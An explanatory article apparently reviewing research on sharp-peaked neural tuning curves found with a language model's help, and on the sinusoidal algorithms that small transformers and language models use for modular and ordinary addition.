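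The fitted values of p for V1 neurons clustered near 1, according to a 2026 poster from University College London, *AI-Discovered Tuning Equations Explain High-Dimensional Population Codes*. The typical tuning curve therefore has a peak shaped almost like a sharp corner.

### Why the peak sets the dimension

Fourier analysis connects the shape of one neuron's curve to the geometry of the whole population. The simplest case is a population in which all neurons share one tuning curve f and differ only in their preferred angle φ, with these angles spread evenly around the circle. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, worked out the spectrum for this case. A symmetric tuning curve is a sum of cosines with heights c_k, so a neuron with preferred angle φ responds as

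f(θ − φ) = Σ c_k · [cos(kφ) · cos(kθ) + sin(kφ) · sin(kθ)]

Each frequency k contributes two patterns of activity across the neurons, cos(kφ) and sin(kφ). Neither is correlated with the patterns from any other frequency, so they are the principal components, each with variance proportional to c_k². The dimension of the population code depends on how quickly the heights c_k shrink as k grows. For a Gaussian of width w radians, the variances fall very steeply, in proportion to exp(−w²k²).

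A corner makes the decline much slower. Suppose the slope of f drops by an amount J at the peak and f is smooth everywhere else. Integrating by parts twice gives

∫ f(θ) cos(kθ) dθ = (1/k²) · [J − ∫ f″(θ) cos(kθ) dθ]

The left side is proportional to c_k. The integral on the right shrinks towards zero as k grows, because the fast wave cancels itself out over any smooth stretch. This leaves J/k², so c_k falls as 1/k² and the variance as 1/k⁴. If the curve has no corner, J is zero and we can apply the same step to the remaining integral, which gains another factor of 1/k². For a perfectly smooth curve we can repeat this step indefinitely, so c_k falls faster than any power of 1/k.

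Other values of p give the same kind of result. For large k the heights are proportional to

Γ(p + 1) · sin(πp/2) / k^(p+1)

where Γ extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. Squaring gives variances that fall as k^(−2(p+1)), the rule that Harris and his colleagues proved for p below 2. Counting components instead of frequencies doesn't change the exponent, since each frequency simply supplies two components. At p = 2 the sine is zero and the power-law term vanishes, which is why the Gaussian doesn't have an exponent of 6.

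The difference is enormous at high frequencies. Take a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 15° and a curve with p = 1, both reaching half their height 17.7° from the peak, on a circle of 180° of orientation. These are the variances at several frequencies, relative to the first:

| Cycles per 180° | Gaussian (p = 2) | Corner (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.0014 | 0.0074 |
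| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0005 |
| 20 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.00003 |

The Gaussian has relatively more variance at low frequencies. Both populations need exactly five components to reach 95% of the variance around the mean, so their dimensions are equal by that common measure. The code with corners is "high-dimensional" because it has a long tail of small components. This is a real property of the code, but it does not mean that the brain spreads most of its activity over hundreds of dimensions.

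The single-cell fits give p near 1, for which the rule predicts an exponent near 4, and the measured exponent is about 4. This agreement is the best evidence for the equation, because the predicted exponent came from the single-cell fits and not from the spectrum. The prediction is slightly inexact because neurons with different values of p contribute differently to the spectrum, and those with the smallest p dominate its far end. A mixed population therefore doesn't have one exact exponent.

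The result is also consistent with the 2019 work, in which Stringer and colleagues proved that a spectrum that declines too slowly would make the population code non-smooth, with tiny changes in a stimulus dominating the activity. Each neuron's curve can have a corner while the population's response to a slightly rotated grating changes only slightly, because the slope on either side of the corner is finite. The average squared slope is proportional to the sum of k² · k^(−2(p+1)), or k^(−2p), and this sum is finite whenever p is above ½.

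### Head direction and fine discrimination

The researchers next tried the equation on head-direction cells, which fire when an animal's head points in a particular direction, whatever the animal is looking at. Neuroscientists usually describe the tuning of these cells with a Gaussian-like bell curve too. In recordings from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, the new equation again fitted better than the classical ones, and its non-smooth peaks again led to a high-dimensional population code. Although the constants had to be fitted again, this is a useful test of whether the equation's form generalizes, because the language model had proposed it for a different variable in a different brain area.

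They also simulated a hyperacuity task, in which a decoder has to tell apart angles that differ by much less than the width of a tuning curve. The decoder was linear, meaning that it computed a weighted sum of the neurons' responses. According to the poster, it could discriminate the angles accurately with the new tuning curves but not with smooth ones, even with arbitrarily large weights.

The variances in the table above help to explain the difference. A decoder whose output changes abruptly with the angle needs high frequencies, and the weights needed for a frequency grow as its variance shrinks. For the curve with a corner, a wave of 10 cycles needs weights about 45 times as large as a wave of one cycle with the same height. For the Gaussian, it needs weights about 780,000 times as large, so even slight noise in the neurons would swamp the signal.

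Sharp peaks don't help with every fine discrimination, though. If a decoder only has to distinguish two known, nearby angles, and every neuron has independent noise of the same size, performance depends on the squared slopes of the tuning curves. In the example above, the Gaussian's average squared slope is about 1.5 times that of the curve with a corner, so the Gaussian would do better. The corner's benefit is that it gives a linear decoder access to many different functions of the angle.

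Real neurons also share noise, which can limit how much a decoder gains from a larger population. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* examines this with recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 V1 neurons in each of five mice. The mice saw gratings between 43° and 47°, with about 1,000 trials per degree. The paper divides the trials at 45° and measures how well subsets of neurons separate the two groups. The information kept growing with the number of neurons and showed no upper bound. So mouse V1 carries fine information about orientation, but the result doesn't show that pointed peaks supply it or, since the mice viewed the gratings passively, that they use it.

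### What the model did and what people did

The language model wrote the equations, including the one with the free exponent. It also interpreted the diagnostic plots, in the sense that its later programs corrected misfits shown in earlier plots. Ordinary numerical code scored the programs.

People did nearly everything else. They noticed the disagreement between single neurons and populations, decided that a better tuning curve might resolve it, prepared the recordings and chose the score. After the search, they recognized what the exponent meant for the population, proved the link between p and the spectrum, and applied the equation to head-direction cells. They also built the simulated decoding task and a model of how a circuit might produce such peaks. The circuit model is a stabilized supralinear network, in which each neuron's output rises faster than its input while inhibition keeps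 activity from growing uncontrollably. This network turns smooth inputs into non-smooth outputs.

Harris says that people could have found the equation themselves but didn't. That seems right, because freeing a fixed exponent is one of the simplest changes to a Gaussian, and the researchers already knew the theorem that pointed towards it. They probably didn't try it because the Gaussian looked good enough on single cells. A program that tries hundreds of small changes and keeps any that raise the score can find such an improvement even when the standard form looks adequate.

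This result depended largely on the choice of score. If the researchers had rewarded only large improvements, or had averaged the error so heavily that the fit at the tip of the curve made no difference, the language model might never have kept the free exponent. It also helped that the result was an equation, because nobody could have read off a large neural network's behaviour at the peak and derived an exponent from it, even though such a network might have fitted the tuning curves just as well.

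### How secure is the sharp peak?

The improvement on single cells was modest, because the new equation helped only with gratings close to the preferred angle. The gain should be small even if the peaks really are corners. For a noiseless neuron whose tuning curve has p = 1 and the width used in the table of variances, the best-fitting Gaussian with a free baseline still explains about 97% of the variance, although its peak is 18% too low. The correct equation can therefore add at most about three percentage points, and less when noise makes up part of the variance.

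Because the scores differ so little, small flaws in the fitting could matter. Letting p vary gives the optimizer one more constant to adjust, and a low p lets the curve rise sharply to match a single response that happens to be high, with little loss of fit elsewhere. In his lecture slides *The neural code*, Harris recommends testing a tuning curve on held-out stimuli, which would expose most sharp peaks of this kind. He also warns that for many tuning functions the optimizer can settle on constants that are only locally optimal. The clustering of p near 1 across many neurons is therefore more reliable than the value for any one neuron.

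Averaging over trials can make a tuning curve's peak look blunter or sharper than it really is. If a neuron's preferred angle shifts a little from trial to trial, perhaps because the eyes move, the average curve is blurred, so these shifts can't explain a sharp peak. Changes in width can, because averaging narrow and wide bells with the same centre gives a more pointed top and longer tails than a single Gaussian has. A suitable mixture of Gaussians gives exactly the curve with p = 1. A neuron whose tuning narrows and widens with the animal's alertness could therefore have a sharp average peak without having one on any single trial. The equation would still describe the average correctly, but a circuit model built to produce sharp peaks would reproduce a feature that the individual trials lack. Fitting trials from different states separately would help to show whether the sharpness comes from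 averaging.

Noise is a greater problem for the population's spectrum. Noise unrelated to the angle has similar power at all frequencies, so it can lift the tail of a smooth population's spectrum and make the decline look slower. The usual remedy is to show each stimulus several times and keep only the variation the repeats share. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, which re-examines the power law in mouse V1, stresses that the estimate is still difficult when there are more neurons than trials. A measured exponent of 4 also describes only a limited range of frequencies. If the real peaks were slightly rounded, over less than the spacing between the gratings, they would still look sharp in these data.

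A spectrum with an exponent of 4 doesn't require a sharp peak. The preprint's abstract says that non-smooth peaks are mathematically necessary for a high-dimensional code of this sort, but the argument from integration by parts works for a corner anywhere on the curve. For example, if a neuron applies a ReLU to a cosine, its activation has a smooth peak, with corners at the two angles where it reaches zero. Its Fourier heights also fall as 1/k² and its variances as 1/k⁴.

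Work from the same university makes this alternative hard to dismiss. Schmutz, Haydaroğlu and colleagues (2025), in *High-dimensional neuronal activity from low-dimensional latent dynamics*, studied populations in which each neuron takes a weighted sum of d hidden variables, sets negative values to zero and raises the rest to a power q. Harris is one of the co-authors. They conjecture, with support from simulations, that the spectrum has the exponent

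α = 1 + (2q + 1) / (d − 1)

With two hidden variables, such as the sine and cosine of an angle, and q = 1, the exponent is 4. With q = 0, each neuron switches on and off, and they derived an exponent of exactly 2. In both cases the hidden variables trace a circle, and the long tail comes entirely from the neurons' thresholds.

They then fitted this kind of model to recordings of about 19,000 neurons per session in mouse visual cortex, using 320 drifting gratings. To remove noise, they predicted the responses of one set of neurons from those of another set on a different repeat of the same grating. The model needed 5.5 hidden variables on average to explain 95% of the explainable variance, whereas a linear model needed 13.9. Some of the hidden variables resembled the sine and cosine of the grating's angle. Applying a threshold to a few smooth signals therefore accounts for much of the population's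 apparent complexity.

The spectrum alone can't distinguish corners at the peak of the curve from corners at its foot, and a neuron could have both. The evidence for the peak comes from the single-cell fits, where the new equation improved the match close to the preferred angle. The poster's classical curves are the Gaussian and its counterpart on a circle, the von Mises curve, exp(κ cos θ). Both are smooth everywhere, so fitting better than they do doesn't rule out a curve with a threshold. The most informative comparison would be to fit a thresholded cosine and the stretched exponential to the same neurons and test both on held-out gratings near the peak and near the foot.

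Nobody knows the true formula for a mouse neuron, unlike for the simulated zebrafish in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), so confidence in the equation has to come from new recordings. The analysis of head-direction cells is the closest thing to a replication so far, but the same lab did it. No other group appears to have repeated the V1 fits, and the equation hasn't been published in a journal. A replication wouldn't need a language model, because the equation is short enough to fit directly to recordings made with finely spaced gratings and enough repeats.

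## Sinusoids in networks trained on modular arithmetic

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number p, the modulus, like the hours on a clock. Small networks can learn this task. It has only p² possible input pairs, so researchers can record every neuron's activation on all of them.

People proposed all the formulas in this section. In the study by Nanda and colleagues, Tom Lieberum noticed that the activations were periodic, and Neel Nanda worked out the algorithm behind them. The formulas are now so well known that a language model could recall them without deriving them.

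### Adding numbers by adding angles

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the networks behind language models, to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorized those pairs and only much later began to answer the others correctly, a delay called grokking. By then it was computing the sums as rotations around a circle.

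It starts by turning a and b into the waves cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), where w = 2πk/p, for a few whole numbers k. It then multiplies these waves and combines the products:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each candidate answer c a score, and the highest score wins:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), summed over the chosen values of k

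The last step only requires a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). By the same trigonometric identity, cos(w(a + b − c)) equals cos(w(a + b)) · cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) · sin(wc), and for each c the network can store cos(wc) and sin(wc) as fixed weights. In the trained network, each frequency also has its own overall weight.

Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The sum is 9, which wraps around to 2. With k = 1, each number is 51.4° further round the circle than the one before, so 5 sits at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. The two angles add up to 462.9°, which is 102.9° after a full turn, and that is the position of 2. The network gets there by multiplying: 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223, the cosine of 102.9°. These are the scores for all seven candidates:

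| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

The wave with k = 1 alone gives the right answer the highest score, but the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 come close. Adding the other two waves lowers every wrong answer's score to −0.5.

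Near misses are a bigger problem for larger moduli. With p = 113, the wave with k = 14 gives a score of 0.998 to an answer that is wrong by 8. The wave with k = 35 gives the same answer a score of −0.990, so the two together rule it out. The network used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

### What a single neuron computes

Most of the network's 512 neurons work with only one of these frequencies. Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's activation with a constant, the four waves and their products in pairs:

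N(a, b) ≈ β₀ + β₁ cos(wa) + β₂ sin(wa) + β₃ cos(wb) + β₄ sin(wb) + products such as β₅ cos(wa) · cos(wb)

This formula explained more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the layer's 512 neurons (84.6%). It fitted the other 79 less well.

To test the fits, the team replaced the activations of those 433 neurons with the formula's values. The network's accuracy stayed the same, and its loss, a measure of error that falls as the right answers get more probability, rose by only 3%. When the team kept only the parts of the neurons' activations that are waves in a + b, the loss fell by 77%, so the remaining parts were mostly noise for predicting the answer.

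A similar test on the neurons confirmed that the network also depends on these frequencies. The output weights use ten directions in the space of neuron activations, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing.

### Weights written down by hand

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, started from the other end and wrote down weights that solve the task. His network has no attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input, and its neurons square their preactivations instead of applying a ReLU. A neuron's preactivation is a sum of two waves with the same frequency:

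h(a, b) = cos(2πka/p + φ₁) + cos(2πkb/p + φ₂)

Squaring it produces the wave in a + b that the task requires:

h² = 1 + cos(2πk(a + b)/p + φ₁ + φ₂) + waves in 2a, 2b and a − b

The neuron then multiplies h² by an output weight for each candidate c, cos(2πkc/p + φ₃). Gromov sets φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, which makes one of the resulting terms ½ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). This term has no phase, so it is the same for every neuron of that frequency and adds up across them. If φ₁ and φ₂ are random, all the other terms have random phases and mostly cancel. With N neurons, the sum of the useful terms grows in proportion to N and the noise only in proportion to √N.

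Gromov then trained networks in the ordinary way and found that φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered tightly around zero. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than his own weights needed, because training produced phases that cancel better than random ones. His weights also work with ReLUs, but they need more neurons.

Gromov's formula is compatible with the one by Nanda and colleagues, although only the latter contains products of waves. Gromov's formula gives a neuron's preactivation, while the other gives its activation after the ReLU, which creates products. If a ReLU neuron has exactly Gromov's preactivation, a sum of simple waves in a and b explains about 74% of the variance in its activation. Adding products of a wave in a and a wave in b raises this to about 96%.

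Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, tested Gromov's formula on a harder task. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19", where it must look up b before adding modulo 59. They predicted that the neurons' preactivations would have Gromov's form, with only the frequency and phases left to fit, and found a near-perfect match. The attention layers fetch the two numbers, and the neurons receive the same kind of input whether a number appeared directly or through a variable. The adding circuit alone got 99.94% of all pairs right. This analysis covers a single training run, but Gromov proposed the formula three years earlier, so Exoo and colleagues couldn't have tailored its form to their network.

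### How the neurons' errors cancel

Many networks add the vectors for a and b before passing the sum to the neurons. A neuron then can't treat the two numbers differently, so φ₁ and φ₂ must be equal, and by Gromov's condition the output phase should be twice the input phase. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both phases in a network with p = 23 and 512 ReLU neurons, and found that the output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase. The neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies, and within each frequency their phases were spread evenly around the circle.

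A single neuron's output contains the right signal plus errors that depend on its phase. Summing over evenly spread phases cancels most of those errors, which He and colleagues describe as majority voting. But equal input phases leave two errors that don't cancel. For neurons that square their preactivations, they proved that the total score for candidate c is proportional to

−1 + (p/2) · [c = a + b] + (p/4) · [c = 2a] + (p/4) · [c = 2b]

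where each bracket is 1 if the equality holds modulo p and 0 if it doesn't. In the example with p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the right answer 2 gets 2.5 and most wrong answers get −1. The exceptions are 3 and 1, which get 0.75 because they equal 2 × 5 and 2 × 4 modulo 7. In the earlier table, 3 did no better than any other wrong answer. Both formulas always choose the right answer, so a researcher who wants to tell them apart has to look at more than accuracy.

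He and colleagues also replaced the ReLU in the trained network without retraining it. The network still answered every question correctly with |x|, x² or x⁴, but got about 4% right with x or x³, which is chance for 23 possible answers. This is because ReLU(x) = ½x + ½|x|, and the ½x parts cancel when the phases are evenly spread. Only the even part of the function contributes, and many functions have a suitable even part.

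### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that networks with these same sinusoids can use two different algorithms. They compared two transformers with p = 59, an ordinary one and one whose attention was fixed to weight the two numbers equally. Both transformers placed the numbers on circles.

They named the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues the Clock. In their account, attention multiplies the waves, so that the network gets the angle of a + b directly. Fixed attention can't multiply anything and can only average the two points on the circle. Their midpoint is

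cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the answers divide the disc into pairs of opposite slices, like a pizza. To find the right slice, the neurons only need absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs. For example, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, so it turns half the angle of a + b into the whole angle. The two algorithms give these scores at each frequency:

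Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The Pizza's extra factor shrinks as a and b move apart on the circle. Here are the scores of the correct answer for four sums that all equal 2 modulo 7, using only k = 1:

| Sum | Difference a − b | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 + 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 + 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 6 + 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.22 |

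If the two numbers lie exactly opposite each other, as 1 and 7 do on a clock face, their midpoint is the centre and gives no information about the answer. A network can compensate by using several frequencies, because numbers that are opposite at one frequency are closer together at another. The network with fixed attention got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

Zhong and colleagues used this dependence on a − b to tell the algorithms apart. They took the correct answer's score for every pair of inputs and calculated

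distance irrelevance = (average standard deviation among pairs with the same difference) / (standard deviation among all pairs)

A distance irrelevance near 0 means that the difference between a and b almost determines the score, as in the Pizza, while a value near 1 means that the difference hardly matters. The distance irrelevance was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention. A separate test measured how similarly the scores respond to small changes in the vectors for a and b. The similarity was 99.4% with fixed attention and 33.4% with ordinary attention. It should be low for the Clock, which multiplies the two inputs.

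"The Clock and the Pizza" compared its two formulas on the network with fixed attention, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variance in the output scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. A researcher who had tested only the Clock formula might well have accepted 75% as a decent fit with some noise.

Partly fixed attention gave results in between, with a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock as attention became more flexible. Wider networks needed more flexible attention to switch. Zhong and colleagues think this is because extra width helps the neurons more than it helps attention.

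### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that the neurons in a Pizza network double the angle, but mainly by trying all the inputs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how they do it. Apart from the factor that depends on a − b, a neuron with phase φ adds ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) to the score of candidate c. Integrating this over all phases gives the desired wave:

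∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a + b − c)), with φ from −π to π

A network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral with a sum of rectangle areas, one per neuron. A neuron's phase sets its rectangle's position along the axis, its activation and output weight for c set the height, and the overall size of its weights sets the width. This explains why the output phase has to be double the input phase, since the integral would otherwise give the wrong result, and why evenly spread phases improve the approximation.

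In Yip and colleagues' main network, the sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They also used the weights to calculate a guaranteed upper bound on the error without running the network on every input. These bounds were 48% to 70%, far above the measured error, but any bound below 100% shows that the integral captures some of the structure in the weights.

The network had fixed attention, so it should have been a Pizza, but the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in its output scores and the Pizza formula only 86%. For the contribution of the ½|x| half of the ReLU alone, the Pizza formula explained 99% and the Clock formula 85%.

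They traced the discrepancy to weaker waves in the neurons' preactivations at twice the main frequency. These waves add most to the correct answer's score when a and b are nearly opposite, which is where the Pizza algorithm is weakest, so the total looks much more like a Clock. Zhong and colleagues had also seen these waves but thought they mattered little to the final predictions. Both observations can be true, since a wave can greatly change the shape of the scores without changing which answer comes first. A formula can therefore fit a network's output very well and still point to the wrong algorithm.

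### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) tried to unify the two accounts through the Chinese remainder theorem. Under this theorem, a number can be identified from its remainders after division by several factors. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

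A prime modulus has no factors to divide by, but waves can narrow down the answer in a similar way. In the example with p = 7, the wave with k = 1 is positive for the candidates 1, 2 and 3, and the wave with k = 3 is positive for 0, 2 and 4, so only 2 is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets, and they found that neurons in Clocks, Pizzas and plain networks without attention all select them. This description covers both the Clock and the Pizza because it leaves out how a network computes the waves, which is where the two algorithms differ.

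Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) address that point in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, a follow-up by many of the same researchers. They downloaded one Clock network and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, grouped the neurons by frequency, and applied principal component analysis to the preactivations. In both networks, two components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed the disc of midpoints associated with the Pizza algorithm.

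They also proved that this shape follows from Gromov's formula. If φ₁ = φ₂ in every neuron, the preactivations depend only on cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb), which form a disc. If the two phases vary independently, the preactivations depend on cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) separately and form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. They found a torus in networks that receive the vectors for a and b side by side instead of added together. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

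The networks' preactivations formed a disc of midpoints, which is good evidence that the neurons do most of the multiplication. If attention did it, as in the Clock account, the neurons should receive a point on the circle at the angle of a + b. Nanda and colleagues' main results are compatible with the neurons doing the multiplication, because they measured waves in a + b after the neurons' ReLUs. They did find that two of the four attention heads multiply waves, but the other two mostly make the original waves larger.

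It is less clear whether the two networks use the same algorithm throughout. The shared disc doesn't by itself explain why one has a distance irrelevance of 0.17 and the other 0.85. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found, however, that neurons in the Clock network are also most active when a and b are close, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a mark of the Pizza. It seems likely that the two networks share a first step and differ in how they correct its weaknesses, but none of these studies confirms this.

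### Why training produces sinusoids

One explanation is that sinusoids separate right from wrong answers unusually well. In the example with p = 7, the right answer scores 3.5 points higher than every wrong one. McCracken and colleagues recount a proof that a network with one layer of neurons gets the largest possible margin between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer by using every frequency. The proof assumes an unusual penalty on large weights, as He and colleagues point out. The proof also describes the best solution without showing that training will reach it.

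He et al. studied the training process. A neuron's initial random weights contain a little of every frequency. Each frequency grows at a rate that depends on its current size and on how far its output phase is from double its input phase. A frequency that starts out larger and better aligned grows faster, widening its lead until it dominates the neuron. This explains why each neuron ends up with one frequency and why the frequencies differ between runs. They compare the process to a lottery, with the initial weights as the tickets. Their proof covers neurons that square their preactivations and start with small weights, and their experiments show the same pattern with ReLUs.

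A preference for small weights may also help explain the sinusoids. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights during training. They found that the sinusoidal solution needs smaller weights than memorization, and that their networks never grokked without weight decay or a similar constraint. But weight decay can't be the whole reason, because Gromov's simpler networks grokked without any such constraint, using plain gradient descent and a squared-error loss.

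*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes a different training algorithm, which learned modular addition in 35 iterations and also produced sinusoidal weights. The task itself apparently has a strong influence on whether sinusoids appear.

### Other moduli, architectures and seeds

Nanda and colleagues repeated their analysis on many other transformers. The last column shows how much of the variance in the output scores a weighted sum of cosines explained:

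| Network | Runs | Frequencies used | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, p = 53 | 5 | 3–4 | 88–98% |
| One layer, p = 109 | 5 | 4–5 | 95–99% |
| Two layers, p = 113 | 5 | 3–5 | 84–92% |
| One layer, p = 113, 50% dropout | 3 | 5–7 | 86–89% |
| One layer, p = 113, 20% dropout | 3 | 8–9 | 71–74% |

Dropout switches off random neurons during training, which probably forces the network to spread its computation over more frequencies. The networks with 20% dropout also did worse on the task. But a network can fit the formula poorly and still perform well. One network, trained on 80% of the pairs, was nearly perfect on the rest even though the formula explained only 64% of the variance in its scores.

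The general form carries over to new random seeds far better than the details do. Four more runs of the original set-up used three or four frequencies each instead of five, and almost none of these frequencies matched the original ones. Yip and colleagues trained 151 Pizza networks. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, and in 78 of those 100, the output phases closely matched double the input phases at every frequency. For most of the frequencies in these 100 networks, the sum over neurons was within 10% of the integral.

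Sinusoids also appear when the modulus isn't prime. McCracken and colleagues tested primes, powers of two and numbers with many factors, and found that the number of frequencies grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Their theory predicts similar growth. For p = 113, it implies that six randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 90% chance of giving the right answer a score at least 0.6 points higher than any other answer, out of a maximum of 6. The number of frequencies also depends on the architecture. Networks with a single layer of neurons and no learned vectors for the numbers use nearly every available frequency, while networks with more layers or learned vectors use far fewer.

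The circles are less universal. Nanda and colleagues found some version of their algorithm in every network that had weight decay and generalized. Zhong and colleagues, who varied the attention and width, classed only 34% of their successful one-layer transformers as circular, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Their test required the four main components of the number vectors to be almost pure waves, so many networks that failed it may still have been mostly sinusoidal. Other networks arranged the numbers along a line or a twisted three-dimensional curve, and nobody has worked out a formula for what those networks do.

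Some other operations need only a small change to the formula. For a² + b² modulo p, Gromov replaced a and b in the waves with their squares, and the network again reached 100% accuracy. For (a + b)², the same approach gave about 50% accuracy, because most squares have two square roots and the formula doesn't determine which one is right. He had no formula for multiplication, although other researchers have since found one. He also had none for a³ + ab² + b, and his trained networks got at most 1% of unseen cases right.

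## Helical fits to numbers inside language models

Several language models represent numbers with sinusoids much like those in small networks trained on modular arithmetic, together with a component that grows with the number. It isn't obvious why a language model would need sinusoids for ordinary addition, which doesn't wrap around. People proposed all the formulas in this section, and the language models were only the networks they studied.

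### Fourier features in GPT-2

Much of the early evidence comes from Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They trained GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer language model, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93" until it got 99.7% of held-out sums right. They then converted the output of each attention and MLP block into scores for the possible answers from 0 to 520, and took the Fourier transform of those scores. The transforms had peaks at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and those for the MLPs also had strong components with much longer periods.

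The short waves narrow down the last digit. For 15 + 93, a wave of period 2 raises the scores of even numbers, and a wave of period 10 raises the scores of numbers ending in 8. The long waves raise the scores of numbers near 108 without singling it out. Adding the five strongest waves in the final scores was enough to put 108 first.

To check that the model depends on these waves, the team filtered them out of the blocks' outputs. They drew the line at a period of 10.4, so period 10 counts as short. Accuracy on the test sums changed as follows:

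| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short periods | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors fit these separate roles. Without long waves in the MLPs, the answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Without short waves in attention, the answers were off by less than 6.

GPT-2-XL got these features from its earlier training on ordinary text. The same network trained only on sums reached 94.4% accuracy, and its scores had no such peaks. The much smaller GPT-2 got 54% of sums right when trained from scratch, but 100% when it started with the pre-trained vectors for the number tokens. Training on addition alone can also produce such features. When Fu and colleagues trained networks this way, they could read a number's last digit from a circle in its vector 84% of the time after training on nine-digit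 sums, but only 11% of the time, near chance, after three-digit sums.

### The generalized helix

Zhou and colleagues identified the periods but didn't write an equation for the activations. Kantamneni and Tegmark wrote one, using three models that can add two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J gets 80.5% of the 10,000 sums right, Pythia-6.9B gets 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B gets 98.0%. Most of the detailed work is on GPT-J, whose neurons are the simplest to analyse.

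A language model reads text in units called tokens, and each number in these sums is a single token. Each token has a running list of activations, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. In GPT-J the list has 4,096 entries. After the first layer, the entries for different numbers showed peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The direction in which they varied most also followed an almost straight line from 0 to 99. The generalized helix combines the two patterns:

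h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

B(a) has nine terms, one linear and eight periodic, with two periodic terms for each of four periods. Each of the nine columns of the matrix C gives the direction in activation space along which one term acts. The linear term gives the number a position on a line, and the periodic terms give it a position on each of four circles. With only one period, the points would wind around the line like the thread of a screw.

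Here are the terms for 37 and two other numbers, with the cosine before the sine:

| Term | 37 | 38 | 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 37 | 38 | 47 |
| Period 2 | −1, 0 | 1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Period 5 | −0.81, 0.59 | −0.81, −0.59 | −0.81, 0.59 |
| Period 10 | −0.31, −0.95 | 0.31, −0.95 | −0.31, −0.95 |
| Period 100 | −0.68, 0.73 | −0.73, 0.68 | −0.98, 0.19 |

The numbers 37 and 38 are almost in the same place on the line and the period-100 circle, but the short cycles separate them. Only the linear and period-100 terms separate 37 from 47, because numbers with the same last digit are at the same point on each short cycle.

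Only eight of the nine terms contribute, since the period-2 sine is zero at every whole number. The set also lacks periods 2.5 and 3.33, which are needed along with 2, 5 and 10 to describe every possible pattern in the last digit. Zhou and colleagues found period 2.5 in both GPT-2-XL and the newer Phi-2, so a fit without it may miss something.

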